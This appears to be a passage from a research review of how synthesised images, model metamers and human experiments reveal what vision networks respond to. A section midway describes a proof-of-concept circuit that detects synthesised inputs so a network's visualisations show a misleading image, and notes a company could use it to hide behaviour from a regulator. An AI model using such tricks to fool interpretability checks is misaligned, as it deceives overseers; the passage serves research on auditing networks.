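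The square had a fixed size, so it could not always cover exactly the part of the image that mattered, and this may have limited everyone's score. Some units were also much easier than others. But synthesised images had no advantage over photographs on the task where their supporters would expect one.

### Larger networks and slightly harder questions

Inception V1 might be harder to interpret than other networks, so *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) repeated the first kind of test on 767 units from nine networks. The study collected more than 130,000 responses, of which about 76,000 passed its quality checks. With photographs as references, people scored around 80% for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than Inception V1, not even those whose decisions were more like people's.

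Photographs helped people more than synthesised images did in every network for which the researchers compared the two. They made no synthesised images for the vision transformers because they knew of no generally accepted method. Robust classifiers tend to produce recognisable ideal inputs, and synthesised images from the robust ResNet-50 helped people significantly more than those from a standard ResNet-50, but still much less than photographs did.

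The researchers then made the task a little harder for two of the networks by taking the photographs from around the 99th percentile instead of the very ends of the unit's range. Such a photograph still excites the unit more than almost all others do. But accuracy fell nearly to chance when the references were synthesised images, and it also fell sharply when they were photographs.

Zimmermann and colleagues thought it unlikely that the harder photographs might excite the unit for a different reason than the references did, because the activations formed one smooth distribution without separate peaks. This is not conclusive, since two kinds of picture can excite a unit equally. Whether or not the reasons differ, an image of what excites a unit most is a poor guide to the rest of its behaviour.

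### A network altered to show the wrong image

These experiments test how well people can use the images. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tested whether the images can misrepresent a network, starting with one they had deliberately altered.

They took Inception V1's unit for "feather", $F$, and replaced it with a small circuit that also uses an unrelated unit $D$, such as the one for "donut". A detector $E$ looks at the input picture and returns 1 if it is a photograph and 0 if it comes from a search for an ideal input. With a very large constant $k$, the circuit's output amounts to

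$$A = \max(0,\ D - kE) + \max\big(0,\ F - k(1-E)\big)$$

For a photograph, $E$ is 1, so the first term is zero and $A$ equals $F$, and the network detects feathers as before. During a search, $E$ is 0, so the second term is zero and $A$ equals $D$. Gradient ascent on the "feather" score therefore produces an image of a donut.

The detector was right on 99.49% of pictures it had not seen in training. The task is easy because the search begins with random noise and never produces anything much like a photograph. When the researchers added such circuits for all the classes, accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could also make the network's ideal inputs show the Mona Lisa.

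Geirhos and colleagues also built a version that needs no detector. Ideal inputs usually activate a unit far more than any photograph does, so they added a component that stays at zero for photographs and dominates the unit's response at higher activations. All 512 units in one layer of a ResNet-50 then had nearly identical ideal inputs, though the network's accuracy did not change.

The researchers present these circuits as a proof of concept, and nothing here suggests that ordinary training produces them. But a company could use them to hide a network's behaviour from a regulator who relied on synthesised images. In the feather example, the regulator could discover the trick by looking at photographs that excite the unit, although Geirhos and colleagues note that others have found ways to manipulate those too.

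### Different activations inside an ordinary network

The altered network misleads people because it processes photographs and synthesised images along different paths. Geirhos and colleagues next looked for something similar in an unaltered Inception V1. For each layer, they measured the rank correlation $r$ between the activations that two pictures produced. They then put the result for ideal inputs on a scale set by photographs:

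$$\text{path similarity} = \frac{r_{\text{ideal}} - r_{\text{other}}}{r_{\text{same}} - r_{\text{other}}}$$

Here $r_{\text{same}}$ compares two photographs of the same class, $r_{\text{other}}$ compares photographs of different classes, and $r_{\text{ideal}}$ compares an ideal input with photographs of its class. A result of 1 means an ideal input for "cat" activates a layer as a cat photograph does. A result of 0 means the ideal input is no closer to cat photographs than a photograph of a pizza is.

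The result for ideal inputs made by Olah and colleagues' method was roughly 0 throughout the first two thirds of the network and rose only in the last third. Geirhos and colleagues accept that some difference in simple features such as edges would be harmless. But they object that the mismatch continues into layers that respond to textures and parts of objects, and they conclude that these images do not explain how the network processes photographs.

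However, the scale can exaggerate the mismatch. Tagade and Rumbelow plotted the correlations before rescaling and found that same-class and different-class correlations were close through most of the network. Rescaling divides by the gap between them, so when that gap is small, a modest difference in correlation can move the result from 1 to 0.

Their main reply is that a better method removes the mismatch. On the scale above, where real photographs of the class score 1, their ideal inputs average about 1.4 for ResNet-18 and 1.6 for InceptionV1. The size of the ideal inputs' activations was also closer to the class average than that of single photographs in 55 of 67 layers in ResNet-18 and 150 of 223 in InceptionV1.

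They had tuned their settings to raise this correlation, but only for goldfish in ResNet-18, so the results for other classes and a second network are not circular. The mismatch that Geirhos and colleagues found is therefore a fault of one method, not of synthesised images in general.

### Whether natural activations make an image faithful

A synthesised image can have natural activations, and so pass the test, without showing which feature the network responds to. A real photograph of a horse in a field also has natural activations, but it doesn't show whether the network responds to the horse or the grass. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledge that passing their test is necessary for trust but not sufficient.

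The altered photographs in *Feature Accentuation* produced activations even more typical of the target class than real photographs did, yet the same method could give an iguana bus-like parts that the network had not detected. The paper also tested whether such images help people predict how a unit responds when the reason isn't obvious from the photographs that activate it most. People were right 58.4% of the time with the altered photographs, 55.9% with those top photographs and 50.3% with neither. The paper reports a statistically significant advantage for its method, but its standard errors are about five points, twice the 2.5-point gap between the altered and top photographs.

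An image can also be natural because it leaves out something the network uses. The classifier's use of the wall was not visible in the image of the moth on an ordinary wall, but it was in the less natural image with a dark wall. Unnatural activations are a good reason to doubt that an image shows how the network responds to ordinary photographs, but they do not prove that the network ignores the features in the image.

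Natural activations also do not solve the problem of deliberate deception. Tagade and Rumbelow acknowledge that their work does not address the circuits that Geirhos and colleagues built.

### What the theorems rule out

Geirhos and colleagues also proved limits on what such images can guarantee. They treat a unit as a function $f$ that takes a picture, with every pixel value between 0 and 1, and returns a number between 0 and 1. They assume the search works perfectly, so the viewer receives the pictures with the highest and lowest activations, along with those two values. From these, the viewer must predict $f(x)$ for every possible picture $x$, and the prediction is judged by its largest error.

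A viewer who always guesses halfway between the highest and lowest activations will never be wrong by more than

$$\frac{f_{\max} - f_{\min}}{2}$$

The first theorem states that no way of reading the images can guarantee anything better than this guess, even if the viewer knows that $f$ is a neural network trained in the usual way to reduce its error. For any such function, there is another of the same kind, with the same two images and the same two activations, for which the viewer does no better than the guess. The second theorem states that the viewer can't even be sure of telling, for every new picture, whether its activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

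Two units can have the same ideal input but respond differently to other images. Suppose a picture has only two pixels, and one unit computes $0.9x_1 + 0.1x_2$ while another computes $0.1x_1 + 0.9x_2$. Both reach their maximum of 1 when both pixels are white and their minimum of 0 when both are black, so their ideal inputs are identical. But if only the first pixel is white, the first unit returns 0.9 and the second returns 0.1.

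This example depends on limiting each pixel separately. If the search had instead limited the length of the input, as in one version of the moth example, the ideal inputs would have pointed in the same direction as the weights, and each linear function could have been recovered completely from its ideal input and score. Changing the limits would not help much for functions as complicated as deep networks.

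The theorems concern guarantees over all possible pictures, most of which look like noise and will never occur in practice. They do not imply that people will usually predict badly on photographs, and Borowski and colleagues' participants predicted fairly well on easy photographs. Tagade and Rumbelow correctly add that no other evaluation offers such a guarantee either, since two networks can agree on every picture in a test set and differ on the next one. However, a large random test set allows a statistical estimate of how often a network will fail on similar pictures, which an ideal input does not.

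### Whether more capable networks have more readable features

A 2026 study by Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, challenges the two-choice test behind many of these results. The study repeated the test with a standard ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, but replaced the photographs that excited each unit most with ones from the middle of its range, which contain almost no information about it. People still scored 60.0% for the ResNet-50 and 53.6% for the transformer, compared with the 50% expected from guessing, apparently because the photographs that excited the unit least allowed them to rule out one answer.

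The new baselines reverse the ranking of the two networks. In the 2023 experiment, people scored 83% for the ResNet-50 and 80% for the transformer. The ResNet-50's score is 23 points above its baseline, and the transformer's is about 27 points above its baseline.

Colin and colleagues therefore designed tests without a wrong answer to eliminate. They compared two vision transformers trained on labelled pictures with four foundation models, which are large networks trained on broad data for many uses. Because one neuron may respond to several unrelated things, they studied features from sparse autoencoders instead of single neurons. A sparse autoencoder breaks a layer's activations into a larger set of features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of 559 photographs, they chose the three features that contributed most to the network's answer.

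Participants saw a synthesised image of the feature, nine photographs that activated it strongly, and heatmaps showing where in each photograph it was active. In one test they clicked where they expected to find the feature in a new photograph. A click scored 50 if the feature's activation at that point equalled the photograph's average, and 100 if it hit the most active point. In the other test they described the feature in their own words. The researchers used a separate network, trained on images and text, to measure how well each description fitted the photographs. They also measured how similar different people's descriptions were. The analysis covers about 13,400 responses from 377 people.

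| Network | Trained on | Location score | Fit of description | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | Labelled pictures | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| ViT-B | Labelled pictures | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | Pictures alone | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | Pictures alone | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | Pictures with text | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | Pictures with text | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

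Chance level is 50 for the location score and 0.19 for the fit of a description. All four foundation models did worse than ViT-B, the transformer of similar size trained on labels, although they classify ImageNet pictures more accurately. So the more capable networks in this group did not have more readable features.

Colin and colleagues call capability and readability uncorrelated, but six networks are too few to establish that. The correlations between readability and performance at classifying pictures or dividing them into regions ranged from −0.48 to −0.77. None was statistically significant, but a real trade-off of that size could easily go undetected in such a small sample. On a third task, grouping parts of a picture into objects, the correlations were close to zero.

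Features were easier to understand when they were active in a small area of the picture, and when the network's measure of broad similarity, such as whether a buffalo is more like a spider or like grass, matched people's judgements. They were not clearly easier to understand when the network relied on the same regions of a picture as people did. People's confidence was also a poor guide, since they were most confident about DINOv2, which had the lowest location score.

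People in the study had several kinds of evidence at once, so it can't show how much the synthesised images contributed to their understanding of the features. Its results may also depend on the measure. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automatic score that agrees well with earlier human results. But *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues, 2026) found that common scores for sparse autoencoder features did not correlate with one another or with an automatic score that the researchers had checked in a user study.

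### What needs a test on real photographs

An ideal input is enough to show that a high score does not require a particular feature, as when a picture without the outline of a starfish gets a very high "starfish" score. The picture can also suggest features that nobody had thought to test. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using such images to explore a network rather than to confirm a theory about it. Even the claim that one part of the picture raised its score needs a check, such as erasing the grass around a lawn mower to see whether the score falls.

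Claims about how a network classifies photographs need an experiment on photographs. The face in ResNet-18's ideal input for "academic gown", for example, suggests that the network uses faces to recognise gowns. To test this, a researcher could take $n$ photographs $x_i$ of people in gowns, make a copy $x_i'$ of each with the face covered, and calculate the average change in the class score:

$$\Delta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[S_{\text{gown}}(x_i) - S_{\text{gown}}(x_i')\big]$$

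Covering a face also makes a photograph look strange, so the researcher should compare the result with the effect of covering an equally large area elsewhere. Adding faces to photographs of gowns on hangers would test the same idea in reverse. Counting how many labels change would also help, because a feature can affect the score without changing the label.

Real photographs that activate a feature need the same caution as synthesised images. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that a feature may have no influence on what the network does next, even if the photographs that activate it all clearly show the same thing. Testing for that influence requires changing the feature inside the network and measuring the effect on the output.

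An ideal input cannot show that a network ignores a feature, because the prior may have suppressed the feature or the search may have reached a high score without it. Evidence that the network ignores the feature would come from removing it from many varied photographs and finding that the network's output does not change. If the output does change, showing people the same altered photographs would test whether they rely on the feature too.

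## Inputs rebuilt from a network's internal representation

Unlike an ideal input, a reconstruction can show that a network ignores a feature. To make one, a researcher records the activations that a photograph produces in a chosen layer, then searches for a different picture that produces the same activations. The later layers receive only those activations, so differences between the pictures do not affect the network's output.

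Vision scientists first used this idea to study colour. Isaac Newton noticed that a mixture of lights can look the same as light of a single wavelength. Such matching pairs are called metamers, and they led to the hypothesis that human vision reduces any light to three numbers, as Broderick, Rufo and colleagues recount in *Foveated metamers of the early visual system* (2026). More than a century later, physiologists found the three classes of cone cell responsible. By analogy, a reconstruction that matches a network's activations almost exactly is called a model metamer.

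### What a match leaves free

Rebuilding an input uses the same search that Ilyas and colleagues used to make their robustified pictures. It starts from one picture and changes it until its representation is as close as possible to that of a target photograph. ResNet-50 reduces the 150,528 numbers of a colour picture to only 2,048, so many different pictures must share almost any given representation. This isn't a fault in itself, since people also recognise a dog in many poses and kinds of light, but it matters whether the network ignores the same differences as people do.

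A rebuilt input can differ from the target even in features the classifier uses, as the moth classifier shows. Its score is 1.1 times the moth's brightness minus the wall's. Suppose the target is an average pale moth, (1, 0), which scores 1.1, and the search starts from a moth of average brightness on a very bright wall, (0, 2), which scores −2. Gradient descent moves the input along the weights and stops at about (1.54, 0.60), which also scores 1.1. Both brightnesses differ from the target's, although the classifier uses both. Its score stays the same only when the wall brightens by 1.1 units for every unit the moth brightens, which is nearly what happens when the light changes.

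The search is driven to change only what affects the classifier, so everything else stays as it was in the starting input. This is why reconstructions from real networks often look like whatever picture the search began with.

### Two photographs with one representation

Engstrom and colleagues took pairs of photographs and changed one, the source, until the last layer of a ResNet-50 represented it in nearly the same way as the other, the target. With a standard classifier, the changed photograph still looked almost identical to the source, and to a person it showed something completely different from the target.

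With a robust classifier, the resulting image resembled the target, whichever source image the search started from. This was also true when the target was a photograph from a class absent from the training data. The researchers then limited how far the search could move from the source. A small change was enough to bring a standard classifier's representation close to the target's. The robust classifier needed changes much larger than the perturbations used in its training, so the resemblance is not just a direct effect of resisting those perturbations.

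The researchers also got recognisable pictures from single entries of the robust classifier's representation without using an image prior, possibly in part because robust training turns weights towards class means. The same search on the standard classifier gave pictures that looked meaningless or much like the starting picture. For VGG16, another standard network, adding random shifts and rotations to the search improved the pictures, but they still showed no clear concept. The researchers could add stripes or red limbs to a photograph and leave the rest intact by stopping the search on the robust classifier early.

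The search used no prior, so a prior can't have produced any recognisable shapes. This removes the concern about priors for robust classifiers, but it doesn't show what standard classifiers use. The researchers again judged the pictures by eye.

Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, found an even clearer case of two different pictures getting the same scores from a network. They built a classifier that keeps all the information in a picture, so it can be run backwards. Its first 1,000 outputs are the class scores, and the others hold everything that the scores leave out. The researchers combined the class scores of one photograph with the remaining outputs of another and ran the network in reverse. The new picture looked like the second photograph but had exactly the same scores as the first for all 1,000 classes. The network's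 error rate on ImageNet was 29.5%, close to the 28.7% of VGG19, an ordinary network. A search for such pictures on a ResNet-152 gave similar results.

They trace the problem partly to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for predicting the label but not for using every cue that predicts it. If a few cues predict the label almost perfectly, learning the others reduces the loss very little, even if people depend on them.

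Robust training does not necessarily stop a network from disregarding changes that matter to people. It teaches the network to disregard small changes, and some of those may matter. *Exploiting Excessive Invariance caused by Norm-Bounded Adversarial Robustness* (Jacobsen, 2019) reports that robust classifiers can be more vulnerable than standard ones to changes that alter what a picture shows but not the classifier's answer.

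### Photographs rebuilt from noise

The largest test with human participants is by Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. They chose 400 ImageNet photographs, 25 from each of 16 everyday categories such as bear, chair and truck. For each photograph and each of several stages of a network, they started from random noise and adjusted it for 24,000 steps to reduce

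$$\frac{\lVert A - A'\rVert}{\lVert A\rVert}$$

where $A$ is the list of activations that the photograph produces at that stage and $A'$ is the list for the adjusted noise. In a network that passes information only forwards, a close match at one stage carries over to all later stages. Earlier stages can still differ.

Such a search never reaches a perfect match, so the researchers used a picture only if it met two conditions. On three measures, its activations had to match the photograph's more closely than those of any of a million random pairs of training pictures matched each other. The network also had to put the picture in the same category as the photograph, out of 16.

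Participants saw each picture for 0.3 seconds, followed by a noise mask, and then clicked on one of 16 icons. Guessing would be right 6.25% of the time, and people recognised roughly 89% or more of the ordinary photographs. One experiment with 22 people covered five standard networks, and a second with 21 people covered five networks trained on larger datasets. For all ten networks, people recognised metamers from early stages well, but accuracy fell at later stages, ending near chance. Many of the late-stage metamers looked like noise, but the networks still gave them the original photographs' labels.

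The same thing happened with sound. Feather and colleagues used two speech-recognition networks to make metamers of two-second speech clips. Twenty people listened and chose the word in the middle of each clip from a list of 793. They recognised far fewer words when the metamers came from late stages of the networks, and these metamers sounded like noise.

Four networks that had learned from pictures without labels gave much the same results, so training on labels is not what makes the metamers hard to recognise. A preference for texture is not the cause either. Networks trained on pictures with altered textures rely more on shape, but their metamers were just as hard to recognise as those of ordinary networks.

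People recognised the metamers of all five adversarially trained image classifiers significantly better than those of comparable standard networks. Training with random perturbations of the same size did not have this effect. But people still recognised late-stage metamers less well than photographs. The researchers also note that having only 16 categories to choose from inflates the scores, since even a badly distorted picture may give enough of a hint.

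More robust networks did not reliably have more recognisable metamers. Across 26 image networks, robustness and recognisability had a correlation of 0.73, but this mostly reflected the gap between networks with adversarial training and networks without it. Among 25 adversarially trained networks, the correlation was 0.31 and not statistically significant. Two modified versions of AlexNet, an older network, resisted perturbations equally well, but the one that smoothed its activations before downsampling them had much more recognisable metamers than the one whose first stage imitated part of the brain. Adversarial training seems to help in some way besides making networks more robust.

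### Metamers that other networks cannot recognise either

If networks trained on the same photographs all discarded the same information, each should recognise the others' metamers. Feather and colleagues tested each network's metamers on all the other networks trained on the same kind of input. The other networks mostly failed to recognise late-stage metamers from a standard ResNet-50, but did better with metamers from robust networks. Across 219 stages of image networks, the metamers that were hard for people to recognise were generally also hard for other networks.

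The researchers conclude that each network ignores some differences that neither people nor other networks ignore, and that adversarial training removes some of these peculiarities. People may have such peculiarities too, but nobody can test this directly, because making a metamer requires access to the activations. The researchers argue that the peculiarities are not an unavoidable part of recognition, mainly because changes to a network's training and design reduced them.

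A 2026 experiment suggests that the peculiarities depend partly on a network's design. In *Family-Constrained Metamers Reveal Symmetric and Antisymmetric Organization of Visual Encoding Models*, Ono, Yamashita and colleagues (2026) used 80 image classifiers from 15 design families to predict people's brain responses to pictures. They then made 9,000 metamers, each designed to preserve the responses predicted by every model in one family. The metamers matched their originals only partly for models from other families, with an average error of 0.413, compared with 0.087 for models from the same family. On this scale, 1 is the typical difference between two unrelated photographs.

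If a network's peculiarities make its metamers unrecognisable, then matching several networks at once should help, because the picture can change only in ways that don't affect any of their representations. Lukas, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers*, tried this by switching between networks every few steps of the search. Late-stage metamers from groups of four convolutional networks looked recognisable, unlike those from single networks. On average, other networks recognised about 42% of the late-stage metamers, compared with less than 20% in most earlier experiments. However, groups of robust transformers produced natural-looking pictures that other networks often failed to recognise.

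These results fit the explanation, but matching four networks also adds constraints, and almost any extra constraint leaves the rebuilt input less room to differ from the photograph. Lukas and colleagues also used other networks and automatic measures of image quality instead of a human experiment.

### How the search affects the verdict

Earlier researchers had disagreed about whether the late layers of standard networks respond to pictures as people do. Nanda, Majumdar and colleagues, in *Do Invariances in Deep Neural Networks Align with Human Perception?*, attribute much of the disagreement to the loss used for the reconstruction. They write it as

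$$\frac{\lVert R(x_t) - R(x)\rVert}{\lVert R(x_t)\rVert} + \lambda\,Q(x)$$

where $x_t$ is the target photograph and $Q$ is an optional penalty. They compared three versions of the search. One had no penalty. Another penalised roughness and other unnatural detail, as many image priors do. The third rewarded pictures for looking different from the target, according to LPIPS, an automatic measure of visual similarity.

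For each network they rebuilt 100 pictures, starting from noise, and used LPIPS to count how many ended up closer to the target than to the starting noise. These are some of the results, in per cent:

| Network and training pictures | No penalty | Penalty for unnatural detail | Reward for looking different |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust ResNet-50, ImageNet | 51.0 | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Standard ResNet-50, ImageNet | 0.0 | 16.3 | 0.0 |
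| Robust ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 63.3 | 79.0 | 0.3 |
| Robust VGG-16, CIFAR-10 | 0.3 | 41.4 | 1.0 |
| Standard ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.0 | 21.1 | 1.3 |

The robust VGG-16 seems to keep much of what people see if the search includes an image prior, and almost nothing if it doesn't. It resisted adversarial perturbations nearly as well as the robust ResNet-18, so here too robustness does not determine how recognisable the reconstructions are.

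Nanda and colleagues recommend comparing networks using the search without a penalty. A prior makes all the networks look more humanlike than they are, and the reward for looking different makes nearly all of them look equally bad. That last result still needs to be checked with people, because the human surveys covered only pictures made without a penalty. LPIPS was used both to guide the search and to score the results, so some pictures may have scored as different from the target while still resembling it to a person.

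In those surveys, people matched the robust networks' reconstructions to the target more often than LPIPS did. For the robust ResNet-50, people chose the target over the noise 99.5% of the time, compared with 54% for LPIPS. For the standard ResNet-50, people chose the target only 5% of the time. The 99.5% does not conflict with the gap that Feather and colleagues found for robust networks, because the surveys' task was much easier. A vague patch of the right colour may be enough to tell a picture from noise without being enough to recognise a bear.

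Feather and colleagues deliberately left out priors, since a prior can hide the differences the test is meant to find. When they added a smoothness penalty for a standard AlexNet, people recognised more of its metamers, but still fewer than the metamers generated from a robust AlexNet without the penalty. Fine-grained noise therefore explains only part of people's failure to recognise the standard network's metamers.

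A learned generator is a much stronger prior on what pictures look like. The method in *Conditioning Source and Velocity* (2026) uses one to rebuild pictures from the features of five networks, and other vision systems give largely the same answers for the rebuilt pictures as for the originals. *FeatInv* (2025) also uses a generative model to turn a classifier's activations back into pictures. These results show that the activations contain a lot of information about the photograph. But some details may come from the generator, as they may with ideal inputs, so Engstrom and colleagues do not consider such reconstructions fully faithful to the network.

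The starting picture may matter too, although Nanda and colleagues found that it made little difference to their scores. In experiments on peripheral vision, Broderick and colleagues found that starting from photographs instead of noise made it easier for people to tell two metamers apart, but not to tell a metamer from its original. They stress that any set of synthesised metamers is a small sample of all possible ones. One unrecognisable metamer proves that a network ignores something people need, but it does not show how many of the network's other metamers people would fail to recognise.

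### Letting people guide the search

All these methods start with what a network ignores and then test whether people ignore it too. *MAME* (Kamao, Ono and colleagues, 2026) instead used people's answers to guide the search. It started from a photograph and used a robust ResNet-50 only to choose directions in which to change it. Each direction altered statistics of how strongly the detectors in one layer respond together.

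Eight people looked at a fixed point while the original and a changed version appeared off to one side, followed by a repeat of one of them. They had to say which one was repeated. After two correct answers in a row, the computer made the next change smaller, and after a mistake it made the change larger. These adjustments led to the smallest change each person could reliably notice.

People were less sensitive to changes based on the network's first layer than to changes based on its later layers. This held for four measures of the difference between images, which matters because the units of different layers are hard to compare. Kamao and colleagues conclude that the network's early processing is less like people's than its later processing.

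This need not contradict the finding that late-stage metamers are the hard ones to recognise, because the two experiments measure opposite kinds of mismatch. An unrecognisable metamer shows that a network is insensitive to something people need, while a large change that people fail to notice shows that they are insensitive to something that affects the network. The participants in the 2026 experiment also had a different task, which was to compare the appearance of pictures seen from the corner of the eye without having to recognise anything.

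### From "unrecognisable" to "other features"

A metamer can be unrecognisable to people even if the network recognises the original only by features that people also use. Suppose people identify a teapot by its spout, handle and round body together, while a network uses only the spout. A search that starts from noise could produce a spout somewhere in the picture and leave the rest as noise, and people might not see a teapot in the result.

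A network can also pass the test while using many features that people don't, because the test measures whether it keeps the features people need. If it used the spout, the handle, the body and a hundred faint patterns that nobody notices, an image that matched its representation would have to reproduce all three visible parts, so people would easily recognise it. Feather and colleagues give the extreme example of a model that passes its input on unchanged. Its metamers would be perfect copies of the original images, but it would explain nothing about human vision.

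Jacobsen and colleagues' explanation for their results makes the teapot case plausible, because training gives a network little reason to learn the handle if the spout is enough. Networks may also differ from people in a more basic way. Feather and colleagues suggest that brains may keep information such as an object's pose separate from the object's identity instead of discarding it. If so, a network could differ from people mainly in how much information it discards.

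For standard networks, though, missing features are probably only part of the explanation. If a late-stage metamer of a bear had kept the fur and lost only the outline, people should have mistaken it for a dog more often than for a truck. But Feather and colleagues found no reliable pattern in people's answers for late stages. Either these pictures kept very little that people can use, or the noise hid it.

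The pairs of photographs that Engstrom and colleagues made are stronger evidence, because the researchers also know what changed. The altered source looks almost the same as the original, but its representation is very different and nearly matches that of a target that looks completely different. The network therefore ignores things that people see. It also responds to something that people hardly see, which a network that used only features visible to people could not do. Some of these changes may still exploit accidental faults in one network, as Nakkiran's perturbations did, instead of features that help it classify photographs.

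What counts as the same feature also matters. A network's detector might respond to spouts in every real photograph but also to certain patches of noise. It would match the human feature exactly on photographs, and only a synthesised picture would reveal the difference. A metamer made of such patches would be unrecognisable even if the network had a detector for everything people look for.

Asking people about parts of a picture instead of the whole object would help distinguish these possibilities. If people who can't name the object in a metamer can still say whether it contains fur or a spout, the network has kept some human features and lost others. If they can't, the experimenter could remove the noise that the network ignores and ask again. If people still find no fur or spout, even though the picture activates the network just as the photograph did, the network is detecting something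 other than the feature people use.

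## Whether robust and generative classifiers sort images as people do

People recognise the metamers of robust classifiers more easily than those of standard ones, which suggests that robust training moves a network's features closer to those people use. If so, searching for a robust classifier's ideal inputs should produce recognisable pictures even without an image prior, and changes to an image that alter the classifier's answer should also alter what people report seeing.

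### Ideal inputs of a robust classifier

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, ran the search on a ResNet-50 that they had trained adversarially on ImageNet. For a class $c$ they looked for

$$x^* = \underset{\|x-x_0\|\le 40}{\arg\min}\ L(x, c)$$

where $L$ is the classifier's loss for that class and $x_0$ is the starting picture. The adversary in training could move a picture by a distance of only 3, so the search went much further. It used no penalty for roughness, no random shifts and no generator. The researchers describe the results as diverse and realistic, and they published randomly chosen examples instead of the best ones.

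The starting pictures already contained some information about the class. Each was drawn at random from a distribution with the same average and covariance as low-resolution photographs of that class, so it had roughly the right colours in roughly the right places. The blue around a synthesised fish might therefore come from the starting picture.

Nobody tested the pictures on people either. Santurkar and colleagues used two automatic scores, which gave conflicting results. On the Inception Score, which is higher when another classifier labels the pictures confidently, the robust classifier's pictures got 259, compared with 233 for BigGAN, then a leading image generator, and 332 for real photographs. On the Fréchet Inception Distance, which measures how far a set of pictures is from real ones, they got 36.0, much worse than BigGAN's 7.4. Santurkar and colleagues point out that their pictures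 are essentially adversarial examples, which often fool other classifiers too. The high Inception Score is therefore weak evidence that the pictures look right to a person.

They also describe a failure with a classifier trained to tell horses from zebras, using a limit on the change to each pixel value instead of on the total distance. The classifier seemed to associate horses with blue sky, and raising the "horse" score didn't turn a zebra into a horse as expected. As noted earlier, a background colour can be a robust feature.

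### Changing what people report

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested people in *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*. They used several versions of ResNet-50 to perturb photographs from nine broad categories, such as dog, bird and crab. The perturbation only had to make the network's answer wrong in one experiment, but had to produce a particular wrong answer in another. In total, 119 people saw pictures for a fifth of a second each and then chose one of the nine categories.

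The largest perturbations in the main comparison had a length of 30. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, and random noise of length 30 hardly affects people's answers. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the picture, would change each pixel value by about 8% of its range, so it is small but visible.

When the perturbations came from a robust network trained with a limit of 3, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. When the perturbations were designed to make an image look like a particular category, people chose that category 60% of the time, compared with about 11% by guessing. Perturbations from a standard network had almost no effect, and the same was true of blending in a photograph of the target category, up to the same limit. With photographs collected from the internet and social media, people chose the target 55% of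 the time.

This is much stronger evidence of overlap than pictures that merely look good to the researchers. The changes generated using the robust network affect how people categorise images, and a feature counts as human if changing it has that effect. These changes went well beyond the distance covered by the network's training, so the training did not guarantee that they would affect people.

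The match was not complete, since people needed a perturbation about twice as large as a second robust network did for the same amount of disruption. When the search started from random noise, people chose the target 70% of the time, although for some categories the pictures were often unconvincing. Having only nine choices may have inflated the scores, since a hint of feathers may be enough to choose "bird" from a list that also contains "crab" and "turtle".

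The search also looked only for changes that raised the network's score, and the experiment then tested whether people responded to them. A perturbation that combined one feature people use with five they don't could still change people's answers. Finding where a network and people differ requires searching for pictures that they classify differently.

### Pictures that set two classifiers against each other

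Searching for pictures that people and a classifier label differently would require a person's answer at every step. In *Controversial stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) instead searched for pictures on which two classifiers disagree. People then labelled the finished pictures, and whatever label they gave, at least one classifier had to disagree with it.

Ordinary test photographs are less useful for judging which classifier works more like a person, because accurate classifiers mostly agree on them. Even when two classifiers differ in accuracy, the more accurate one may work less like a person. Golan and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates pets from wild animals by the traces a camera leaves in a photograph, which is possible because owners use phones and wildlife photographers use professional equipment.

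To make classifier A answer "7" and classifier B answer "3", they searched for a picture with a high value of

$$\min\{\,p_A(7),\ 1-p_A(3),\ p_B(3),\ 1-p_B(7)\,\}$$

where $p_A(7)$ is the probability that A gives to "7". Taking the minimum means that all four conditions must hold at once. The search started from noise and used gradient ascent.

The first experiment used 720 such pictures, made with nine classifiers of handwritten digits, and 30 people rated how likely each digit was to be present. The second had two rounds, each using 420 pictures made with seven CIFAR-10 classifiers, and 60 people took part in total. Pictures made with two standard classifiers usually looked meaningless. Robust classifiers predicted people's ratings better than standard ones did on CIFAR-10, but no classifier in either experiment predicted them as well as other people's ratings did.

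A meaningless picture is a poor test of where people draw the line between two categories, because they may not think it belongs to either. Reznik and colleagues therefore searched through pictures that BigGAN could draw. They used four robust ImageNet classifiers, two convolutional networks and two transformers, and eight classes, including "lion", "race car" and "tailed frog". For classifiers A and B with target classes $a$ and $b$, they minimised

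$$-\log p_A(a\mid x) - \log p_B(b\mid x)$$

The search adjusted 130 numbers, of which 128 controlled the details of the picture and two controlled the mixture of the two classes. In each round it tried 22 sets of numbers and moved towards those that worked best. This produced 1,008 pictures, three for each combination of the six pairs of classifiers and 56 ordered pairs of classes. Ten people judged each picture, choosing between the two labels and marking their choice as certain, hesitating or guessing.

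Each classifier matched people's choices only about half the time on the pictures that targeted it, while the majority of other participants matched them about 86% of the time. Confusion about the pictures does not explain this gap. On pictures where all ten people agreed, the four classifiers matched them 45.3% to 54.5% of the time. On answers that people marked as certain, the classifiers matched 48.0% to 52.6%, compared with about 93% for the majority of other participants. A measure that also took confidence into account showed a weak match with people for the two convolutional networks, but no significant match for the transformers.

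### Which part of the chance result the design forced

On every picture, the two targeted classifiers gave opposite answers, so each person's choice matched exactly one of them. Average agreement with people across all four classifiers therefore had to be about 50%, however human-like they were as a group. Individual classifiers could still score above or below 50%.

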